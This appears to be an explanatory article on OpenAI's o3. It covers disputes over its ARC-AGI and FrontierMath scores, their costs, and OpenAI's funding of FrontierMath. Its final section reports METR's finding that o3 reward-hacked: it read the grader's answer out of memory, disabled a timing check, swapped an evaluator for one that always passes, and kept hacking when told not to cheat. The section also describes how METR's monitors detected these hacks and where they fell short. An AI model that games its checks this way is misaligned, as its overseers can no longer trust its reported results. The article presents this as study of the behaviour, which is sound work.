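# OpenAI's o3: benchmark claims, reward hacking and hallucination

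## What o3 was and what its ARC-AGI scores measured

o3 is a reasoning model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An ordinary chatbot model starts on its answer straight away. A reasoning model first writes out a working-through of the problem, called a chain of thought, and answers only at the end of it. In the system card that accompanied o3's release, OpenAI described training the model by large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains of thought, through which it learns to try different strategies and catch its own mistakes.

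Reinforcement learning of this kind is usually outcome-based. The model attempts a problem with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that has to pass some tests. Only the result is graded. If it passes, training makes everything the model wrote to reach it more likely next time.

A reasoning model also tends to be more accurate, without further training, when it writes a longer chain of thought or attempts the same question many times. The computation used to answer a question is called test-time compute, and much of the difficulty in interpreting o3's scores comes from how much of it OpenAI used.

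OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, with record scores on a set of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It never released that model to the public. On 16 April 2025 it released a different version under the same name, in ChatGPT and in its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model). ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, calls the December version o3-preview to distinguish it from the released o3. OpenAI released o3-pro, a slower and more thorough variant, on 10 June 2025.

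OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave 26 August 2026 as the date o3 would be retired from ChatGPT, and the company's schedule of model shutdowns lists 11 December 2026 as the end of API access to o3 and o3-pro.

### The puzzles and the December test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out something it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. For example, the rule might remove the topmost and bottommost shapes and leave everything in between. The solver gets a new input grid and has at most two attempts to produce the matching output, with every cell correct. Language models normally receive each grid as a block of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit per colour.

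The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) says that every puzzle follows a different logic, so it should be impossible to prepare for any of them. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, has 1,000 puzzles. The 800 public ones include 400 easy puzzles for training and 400 harder ones that researchers can use to test their systems. ARC Prize withholds 100 for its competition and another 100, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models. That set is only semi-private because testing sends the puzzles to a company's servers, so they could leak.

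ARC Prize ran the December test itself, at two compute levels that OpenAI chose. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The best earlier score on ARC Prize's public leaderboard was 53.6%, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's previous reasoning model, had scored 18% with a single attempt.

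With only 100 puzzles, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either side of 75.7% and between 6 and 7 points either side of 87.5%, if the puzzles count as independent draws. That is far too little to explain a jump from the fifties, and scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles were similar (82.8% and 91.5%). A bigger gap in the write-up is that ARC Prize did not explain how the system reduced 1,024 samples to the answers it submitted, even though choosing the right answer is part of solving a puzzle.

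### What the runs cost

The dollar figures for these scores have changed twice, the first time by a factor of ten, although the runs are the same.

o3 used about the same amount of text per attempt in both runs. Across the 100 semi-private puzzles, the 6-sample run used 33.5 million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and the unit OpenAI bills by), and the 1,024-sample run used 5.7 billion. That is 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the first run and 57 million in the second. Dividing by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The 1,024-sample run used more tokens because o3 made about 170 times as many attempts at each puzzle.

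OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of its test runs using another model's price. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison noted a cost of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the 400 public puzzles (Willison 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was $60 per million, the same as OpenAI charged for o1's output. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive model, in March 2025, and to o3-pro's $80 per million in December 2025.

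ARC Prize's table still lists that same public run at the March price of $600 per million tokens, for a total of $66,772, ten times the original figure. The other three rows all work out at $80 per million, so it looks like nobody updated this one. At $80, the run should cost about $8,900, or $22 a puzzle instead of the $167 in the table.

Here is the semi-private test at each price:

| Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 6 samples, whole run | 1,024 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, whole run |
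|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $2,010 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $20,100 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $2,680 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

(ARC Prize lists $26 for the cheap run at the latest price, which is $26.80 with the cents cut off.)

Most of the other figures fit this arithmetic. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gave about $3,400 per puzzle for the original estimate and up to $30,000 for the revised one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. The $200 matches o1-pro's price, but the $20,000 doesn't, because 57 million tokens at that price come to $34,200.

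These estimates use retail prices for other models, the closest of which is o3-pro, so they don't show what OpenAI actually spent. Even the lowest estimate is well above the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize says it paid people.

The price affects whether the 6-sample run qualifies for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which has a cost limit of $10,000. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* originally set the limit without tying it to particular puzzles. ARC Prize's current policy applies it to a single run on the semi-private set. Under that policy, the run qualifies at $60 or $80 per million tokens but exceeds the limit at $600. If the public puzzles count too, it qualifies only at o1's price of $60, since at $80 the total is roughly $11,600.

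The 1,024-sample run exceeds the cost limit at every price. At $342,000, it was already 34 times over before the switch to o1-pro pricing. The switch therefore doesn't explain the run's absence from the leaderboard, which Sherwood News noticed in the same month.

### Training on the test's own practice set

ARC Prize's December write-up carries a note on the word "tuned". OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, about 300 of the 400 easy puzzles, and gave no further details. ARC Prize added that it hadn't tested a version without this training, so it didn't know how much of the score came from it. (ARC Prize later used the looser phrase "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be a much bigger deal if it covered all 1,000 puzzles. The December wording is the more specific one.)

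The defence is that a training set is meant to be trained on. Chollet and colleagues say its purpose is to show the format and teach the basic concepts that the test assumes. Other entrants went much further. The MindsAI team, which had the top score in the 2024 competition, trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles and on synthetic ones, then trained it again on each test puzzle as it came up. Training on 300 easy puzzles is modest by comparison. ARC Prize also treats a gap of more than 10 points between public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting, and o3-preview's gaps were 7 and 4 points.

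ARC Prize announced that o3 could adapt to novel tasks with an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and compared its 75.7% with the 5% scored by GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model. Some of that gap could be due to practice. GPT-4o got a plain prompt, while o3 had practised on 300 puzzles, which may have taught it how the grids work, what kinds of rule to expect and what an answer looks like. The overfitting check wouldn't detect this, because such familiarity helps on public and hidden puzzles alike. But mere exposure to the puzzles can't account for the whole gap, since the public ones have been on GitHub for years and GPT-4o had probably been exposed to them too.

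Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) later came to share a version of this worry. In *ARC Prize 2025*, they argue that a model can overfit even to puzzles it has never seen if those puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, and they believe this is now happening with ARC-AGI. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct digit-to-colour code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 is newer than o3, and they can't quantify how much the familiarity helps.

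The 75.7% score is fair as a competition result, but using it to measure adaptation to novelty would also require running the untuned model at 6 samples as a control. That run would have cost two or three thousand dollars at o1's or o3-pro's price.

### The retest of released o3

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that had not been trained directly on ARC, but by then nearly everything else about the model had changed too.

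Users could run released o3 at low, medium or high reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Answering those seven would have raised its score to at most 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor in the same format, released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise.

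At high effort, the model mostly timed out or failed to respond. It returned answers to 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. Its score on all 100 would be 30% if the other 63 were counted as wrong, as ARC Prize did with the missing seven, and 93% if they were all counted as right. The lower figure is worse than the model's score at low effort, so the 82% doesn't show that it matched o3-preview's 75.7%.

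The 37 answered puzzles can't represent the rest either, because they weren't a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were right more often, and the puzzles that never got an answer tended to be ones that models failed with less compute. ARC Prize kept the score off its leaderboard and asked people not to report it as a result.

That leaves released o3, at its best usable setting, about 23 points below o3-preview's cheap run and 34 or 35 below the expensive one. ARC Prize lists five differences between the versions:

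- Released o3 is a different underlying model.
- o3-preview handled only text, while released o3 also takes images.
- OpenAI does not offer the public the level of test-time compute that o3-preview had.
- OpenAI says it did not train released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, though some indirect exposure to the public puzzles is likely.
- OpenAI fine-tuned released o3 for chat and other products.

The drop can't be confidently attributed to any one of these factors, because the ARC practice, the compute and the model itself all changed at once. Their effects may not simply add up, since extra attempts help more when a model already gets close. Separating them would take runs that change one thing at a time, such as o3-preview without the 300 puzzles, or released o3 with six samples and o3-preview's method of choosing among them, and ARC Prize has published neither.

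### Chollet's explanation, and how it has held up

Chollet also tried to explain why o3-preview did so well. In his view, older language models store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits the prompt, so they fail when a puzzle needs a program they don't have. He suggested that o3 builds a new program by searching through possible chains of thought, each a program in plain language, while a second model presumably scores them. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that searches through moves in board games.

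He called the result a genuine breakthrough, but he did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and it failed about 9% of the public evaluation set even with 1,024 samples. He rightly introduced his account of the search mechanism with the words "we can only speculate", but by the end of the same post he was stating it as fact.

The token counts don't require a search of this kind. Chollet attributed the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle to the system exploring an enormous number of paths and backtracking. But 57 million tokens is 1,024 attempts of 56,000 tokens each, and OpenAI chose the number of attempts. Simply repeating the attempts would have used as many tokens. Each attempt may well involve something like search without a second model, which would fit OpenAI's description of models that learn to try strategies and correct themselves.

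By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues were making the milder claim that one can interpret a chain of thought as a natural-language program. They also argued that current models' reasoning depends on how well their training covered the subject, in a way that human reasoning does not. This is in tension with the December 2024 claim that o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models.

The rules o3 finds can be studied without knowing how it finds them. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with the released model in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Melanie Mitchell, a member of the team, now sits on the academic panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around one basic idea such as inside and outside. The model had to state its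 rule in words and give the output grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong.

o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it received them as digits and ran at medium effort with access to Python. People got 73% right. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

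Some of the models' rules are very odd. In a puzzle where the top and bottom shapes vanish, o3 proposed deleting every shape of the smallest size, which doesn't fit the examples. In another, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by finding the rarest digits, sorting them and returning the second smallest.

When o3 had to work from images, by contrast, it often found the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid. Only 29.2% of its grids were correct, though 40% of its rules captured the intended idea.

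The 27% can't safely be applied to the December scores. The study tested the released o3, without the high setting, on puzzles that may be easier to solve with shortcuts than the real ARC-AGI ones. People saw the puzzles as pictures while the model got digits, and nobody has checked whether people reading digits would use the same shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it solved the puzzle, though rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked.

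The study still seems to be the best available evidence on Chollet's reading, and it supports part of it. A model that finds an unintended rule fitting all the examples has still had to come up with a rule for that puzzle. But the study undermines the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, because a rule about which digit is rarest can fail if someone recolours the grid.

The released version of o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By 3 February 2026, the top verified score was 72.9%, at $38.99 a puzzle, achieved by the system described in Land (2026), *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure is best read as a minimum for the current top score. ARC Prize now also tests models on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

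## The FrontierMath score and OpenAI's funding of the test

ARC Prize ran the December ARC-AGI test itself, but OpenAI did its own testing for its other record that day, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, took no part in the run. OpenAI had also paid for the problems, owned them and had the answers to most of them. The public learned most of this only in January 2025.

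### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems, to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that they don't end up in the training data of the models it tests. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days.

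The original problems come in three tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts 20% at roughly undergraduate level, 40% at graduate level and 40% at research level. (Epoch added a harder Tier 4 in 2025, after the o3 results.) A model could therefore score 25% without solving any research-level problems, by solving every undergraduate problem and an eighth of the graduate ones.

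FrontierMath grades a model's final answer and doesn't require a proof. In the setup Epoch describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model gets a point if its answer matches the stored one. This makes marking easy and objective, but a good guess or a numerical shortcut gets the same point as a full solution. In a comment under the 2025 post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark thought they varied greatly in how guessable they were.

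### Two scores for one model

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented the result on the launch livestream. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes him as saying that every other available model scored under 2%, while o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figures on OpenAI's chart as 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best. OpenAI didn't explain how much computation "aggressive" meant.

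It also published a lower score for o3, which got much less attention. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later pointed out that the announcement had two figures, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He said Epoch didn't know what the higher one meant. It could reflect extreme amounts of computation, extra tools, a majority vote over many attempts, or some combination.

The comparison with 2% is misleading if the other models were run only at ordinary settings, as they presumably were. A fairer comparison would use o3's lower score, which is still up to five times the previous best.

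### Who paid, and who knew

Epoch published its paper on FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, the day of the o3 announcement, it added a line thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

In January, one of Epoch's contractors complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. According to The Decoder's report on the post, they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, relayed similar complaints from six contributors on X. They had told Hong they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most weren't sure they would have taken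 part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He also confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions.

Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors couldn't study the test as OpenAI could.

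The clarification also shows that the contract explains only part of the secrecy Besiroglu attributed to it. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for their work.

Besiroglu also overstated how independent the holdout set was when he called it "unseen-by-OpenAI", and he wrote as if it were already available to check OpenAI's results. Epoch was still putting it together, and OpenAI was going to see the problems. In Reddit statements quoted by Search Engine Journal, Glazer said he thought the 25% was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout problems. He promised that this test would be "airtight". Epoch doesn't appear to have published a holdout score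 for o3 since.

### What OpenAI could have done with the answers

Nobody disputes that OpenAI had access to the problems, but whether it trained o3 on them is much harder to establish, because the only evidence is what people said. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on them, a weak safeguard because outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further than the agreement and wrote on X that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when Meyer published his article. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is close, told the magazine that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly", and that people shouldn't take the company seriously if it didn't.

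A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. It can try several versions of a model on the problems, keep whichever scores best, and adjust its methods accordingly. The contributor quoted earlier from *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suspected OpenAI of doing this, at least indirectly. McAleese's denial, taken at face value, rules this out, but the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, doesn't prohibit it.

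A rough calculation limits how much the simplest version of this could have raised the score. If OpenAI had run ten equally good versions of o3 on 180 problems, the size of the December set, and reported the best result, luck alone would have put that result around 3 to 5 points above the model's real level, or less if the versions tended to solve the same problems. That could lift a model's score from 20% to 25%, but not from 10% to 25%.

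Repeatedly adjusting the training to suit the test could achieve more, but there wasn't much time for it. Glazer joined the project in September 2024, according to Scientific American, and the set of 180 problems is dated 26 November, less than four weeks before the announcement. OpenAI may have received some problems earlier.

A better check is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on those Epoch holds back. If the access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the first set. Epoch has made this comparison for later models. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. Similarly, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the available Tier 4 problems and 55% of the held-out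 ones.

On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, at 52% against 42% on the rest. But Epoch was holding back the solutions to only 53 of those problems, so the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either side. The Tier 4 comparison is also cleaner, because OpenAI had neither the problems nor the solutions for the held-out part. On the lower tiers, OpenAI had every problem and could have worked out the missing solutions itself.

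This is mild evidence about how OpenAI treats the benchmark, but it comes from later models and doesn't test o3 directly. A similar comparison for the released o3 would be nearly useless, because a model that solves 10% of problems would be expected to solve only about five out of 53.

### The retest, and the same gap in o3-mini

On 18 April 2025, two days after o3 came out, Epoch published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored between 15% and 19%.

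Something similar had already happened with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported in the release post that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, and described the numbers as provisional. When Epoch tested o3-mini, it got a score of 11%.

The table converts each score into a number of problems solved. The margins are calculated as if the problems were independent draws, and the last column shows how much each score could plausibly vary by chance alone.

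| Model | Tested by | Score | Problems in set | Problems solved | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, higher figure | OpenAI | 25.2% | 180 | about 45 | ±6 |
| o3-preview, lower figure | OpenAI | at most 10% | 180 | at most 18 | ±4 |
| Released o3 | Epoch AI | about 10% | 290 | about 29 | ±3.5 |
| o3-mini (high), with Python | OpenAI | over 32% | 180 | about 58 | ±7 |
| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | 11% | 290 | about 32 | ±3.5 |

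(25.2% of 180 is 45.4 problems. You can't solve 0.4 of a problem, so the figure is probably an average over several runs, unless OpenAI used a slightly different set.)

The two o3 scores differ by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap for o3-mini is even bigger. Epoch AI has suggested three possible causes: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), it may have used more test-time compute, or the change from 180 to 290 problems may have made the test harder. Another possible cause for o3 is that the released version was a different model from the one OpenAI tested.

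The change of problems can't do the job alone. Suppose released o3 could still solve 45 of the original 180, and failed every single one of the new ones. It would score 45 out of 290, or 16%. Epoch also took ten problems out of the private set to publish as samples. If o3 had solved all ten of those, the score drops to 12%, which is close to Epoch's result, but this requires the worst possible luck on every count. The same exercise for o3-mini gives a minimum of 17%, well above the 11% that Epoch found. (All this assumes that Epoch kept the old problems when it expanded the set.)

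OpenAI hasn't described its scaffold, so it's hard to say much about it. Access to Python can't be the whole difference, since Epoch's setup allows that too.

The evidence for test-time compute is better. Glazer had access to the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and described it as extremely long. The model checked its own steps, caught many of its errors and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. Epoch's tests allowed less reasoning. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit tenfold to 1,000,000 tokens per problem because models kept exceeding the old one, so o3 presumably had about 100,000 in April 2025.

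The 25.2% was most likely a real score that depended on far more computation than users could buy. OpenAI's lower figure for o3-preview agrees with Epoch's retest, and the o3-mini results show that a gap this large can arise without a change of model. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher level of performance from o3-mini. Why the extra computation helped so much on the hard problems remains unexplained. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems, barely below its overall score, while Epoch found that the model at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers.

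Even the higher scores were a poor guide to general mathematical ability. When OpenAI announced the 25%, Glazer expected o3 to do brilliantly at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its main author, a former silver medallist there, tried o3-mini on competition problems after it had scored 32%. To the author's knowledge, it couldn't solve any recent Olympiad problem, and it did worse on easier competitions than the author had in ninth grade. The author used the ordinary chat interface and gave it only a few tries, so the model didn't have OpenAI's extra computation. But the author also plausibly attributed the gap to FrontierMath's format, because it is surprisingly hard to write a problem that has a numerical answer and still needs a creative idea.

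### Errors in the answer key

The same author noticed that the first of Epoch's public sample problems, which had been online for four months, made no sense as written because of a faulty formula. The mathematician who wrote the problem thanked the author and corrected it, though he thought "nonsense" was too strong a word because models seemed to understand what he had meant.

In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. It fixed 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed 5 more, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The audit addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, including Tier 4.

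A model usually gets no credit for a correct solution when the stored answer is wrong, so both of the old o3 scores probably understate what the models could do. As a rough illustration, if a third of the problems in each set were impossible to get right, then o3-preview solved 45 out of 120 sound problems (38%) and released o3 solved 29 out of 193 (15%), which widens the gap between them. The errors may not have been spread so evenly, but higher scores would fit what happened to other models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings were broadly unchanged.

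The audit also suggests another explanation for an estimate from October 2025. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch counted every problem that any model had solved in any run, and got 57%. It guessed that the total would stay below 70% however many times the models were run. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have reached about the same limit. Before the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the first three tiers and 38% on Tier 4 in Epoch AI's tests.

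Epoch has rescored a selection of notable models on the corrected problems, but o3 doesn't seem to have a published score. Epoch could still test the released version before API access ends, but only OpenAI could rerun o3-preview.

The old errors in the answer key could also help show whether o3-preview was trained on the answers. A model that had memorised the key would reproduce its errors, while one that solved the problems itself should rarely arrive at the same wrong answer unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author. If OpenAI kept o3-preview's December answers, it could compare them with the ones Epoch has since corrected. Neither organisation appears to have published such a comparison.

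## Reward hacking in METR's tests of o3

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, tested o3 as an agent. The model worked on each task over many steps, writing code, running it and reacting to the results, whereas ARC-AGI and FrontierMath both grade a single final answer. In some runs, o3 got its score by tampering with the scoring program or exploiting the task's setup instead of doing the task. This is usually called reward hacking.

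### The test

METR gives the model a task and tools in a computer environment, and a program scores the result. Most of the tasks come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, many of them scored pass or fail. RE-Bench is a handful of AI research problems, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. On RE-Bench, the model can read the entire scoring program.

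According to OpenAI's system card, METR's pre-release testing took 15 days and used earlier checkpoints of o3 (copies of the model saved partway through training). METR published its results on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes METR as saying that it "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds" and that more effort would probably produce higher scores.

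METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on the tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For o3, this was about 90 minutes, which is how long such tasks take skilled people, not how long o3 spent on them.

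METR scored successful hacks as zero. That makes sense for measuring useful work, but it could slightly understate o3's ability, since o3 might have been able to solve some of those tasks without hacking. Any hacks that METR missed would inflate the estimate.

Both effects are probably small next to the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised its estimate of o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 121, with a confidence interval of 74 to 201, after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and fixing or removing some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to hack. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates that March, so the current figure may differ. Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

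### What o3 did

One task asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The grader computed the correct answer, then timed o3's kernel and compared its output with that answer. o3's program searched the data of the functions running at that moment, found the grader's answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The kernel therefore appeared to give correct results in almost no time.

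In another case, o3 had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. It replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reports success. Then it submitted a trivial program for every problem and got a perfect score.

Neither of these cases looks like an honest misunderstanding. o3's comments in the kernel code explain the trick and call it a "shortcut path". METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which describes both cases, says that o3 generally spelled out what it was doing, whereas another research group, Transluce, found invented actions in its answers to users.

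### How often it happened

The published rates range from under 1% to 100%, because they cover different tasks and METR did not always count the same thing.

According to OpenAI's summary of the pre-release report, METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts. On the kernel task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, or 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be from 9% to 40%. METR's June report gives a rate of 0.7% on HCAST and more than 43 times that on RE-Bench, which works out to 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, which was to speed up a script that trains a model, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

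A 1% overall rate is hard to reconcile with 30% on RE-Bench. If both came from the same count, only about one run in 100 could have been on RE-Bench, so the 24 kernel runs alone would imply at least 2,400 runs in total. METR's evaluations now involve about 1,000 runs. A more likely explanation is that the June count was more thorough. By then, METR had read every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where it had seen hacking, and had found many failed hacking attempts.

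These rates all come from an earlier version of o3. METR says it saw similar results with the released version but didn't publish separate rates for it. All the examples in METR's June report come from the released version.

### How METR found the cases

On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and read through those runs manually. This method doesn't work on HCAST, where scores can't go above 1 and a hack looks the same as an ordinary pass. For HCAST, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs and flag possible cheating. Both methods raised a lot of false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

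METR thinks it missed some reward hacks. It tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model and found five hacks. The monitor caught four of them, and the search for high scores caught the fifth along with two of those four. There may have been others that neither method found.

Five cases from a different model are too few to calculate a correction for o3. But even if the monitor missed half of the hacks on HCAST, the rate there would be 1.4%, far below the rate on RE-Bench.

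Some cases were also hard to classify. In the programming-contest task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the behavior looked like a habit from training, though it acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist might not be cheating. It excluded another task in which models used forbidden operations, because it couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule. Counting the attempts to read answers raised the RE-Bench reward hacking rate, and excluding the other task probably lowered it.

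METR also checked whether the hacking showed up in o3's chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't normally share. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that the classifier was right. The reasoning was terse and often not in full sentences, but it closely matched what o3 described in its output.

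This is good evidence that o3's private reasoning revealed the hacks that the classifier found, but it can't show how many the classifier missed. Even if none of the ten random cases involved hacking, up to a quarter of the remaining queries still could have.

### Did o3 misunderstand the tasks?

METR's view is that o3 learned in training to cheat for a higher score, and did so in the tests even though it could recognise that users didn't want it to. (o3 received no reward during the tests themselves.)

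METR asked o3 whether one of its own hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. These answers don't prove that o3 considered the user's intention while acting, because a model may recognise a bad plan only when asked about it. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were in line with what the user wanted.

METR tested whether added instructions would stop o3 from hacking the script-speeding task. It ran four variants 20 times each and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs.

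The 70% hacking rate comes from 20 runs, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. The rate may also be too low, because OpenAI's systems occasionally blocked a prompt for violating its usage policy, and METR reran those attempts. If blocks were more common when o3 was hacking, some hacks were not counted.

METR concedes that o3 may have treated the tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, and that the scientific story was contrived enough for o3 to see through. But a plain instruction not to cheat should matter even in a game, and it had little effect.

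o3 hacked far more often on RE-Bench than on HCAST, probably in part because it could see the scoring program. METR suggests that this made the scoring easier to bypass and gave the model the idea, though it adds that RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and used different scaffolds. These explanations are compatible with a learned habit of cheating, since a model with that habit would also cheat more when cheating is easier. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and access as the models, and pays them more for better scores. It knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. However, people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally caught them doing that.

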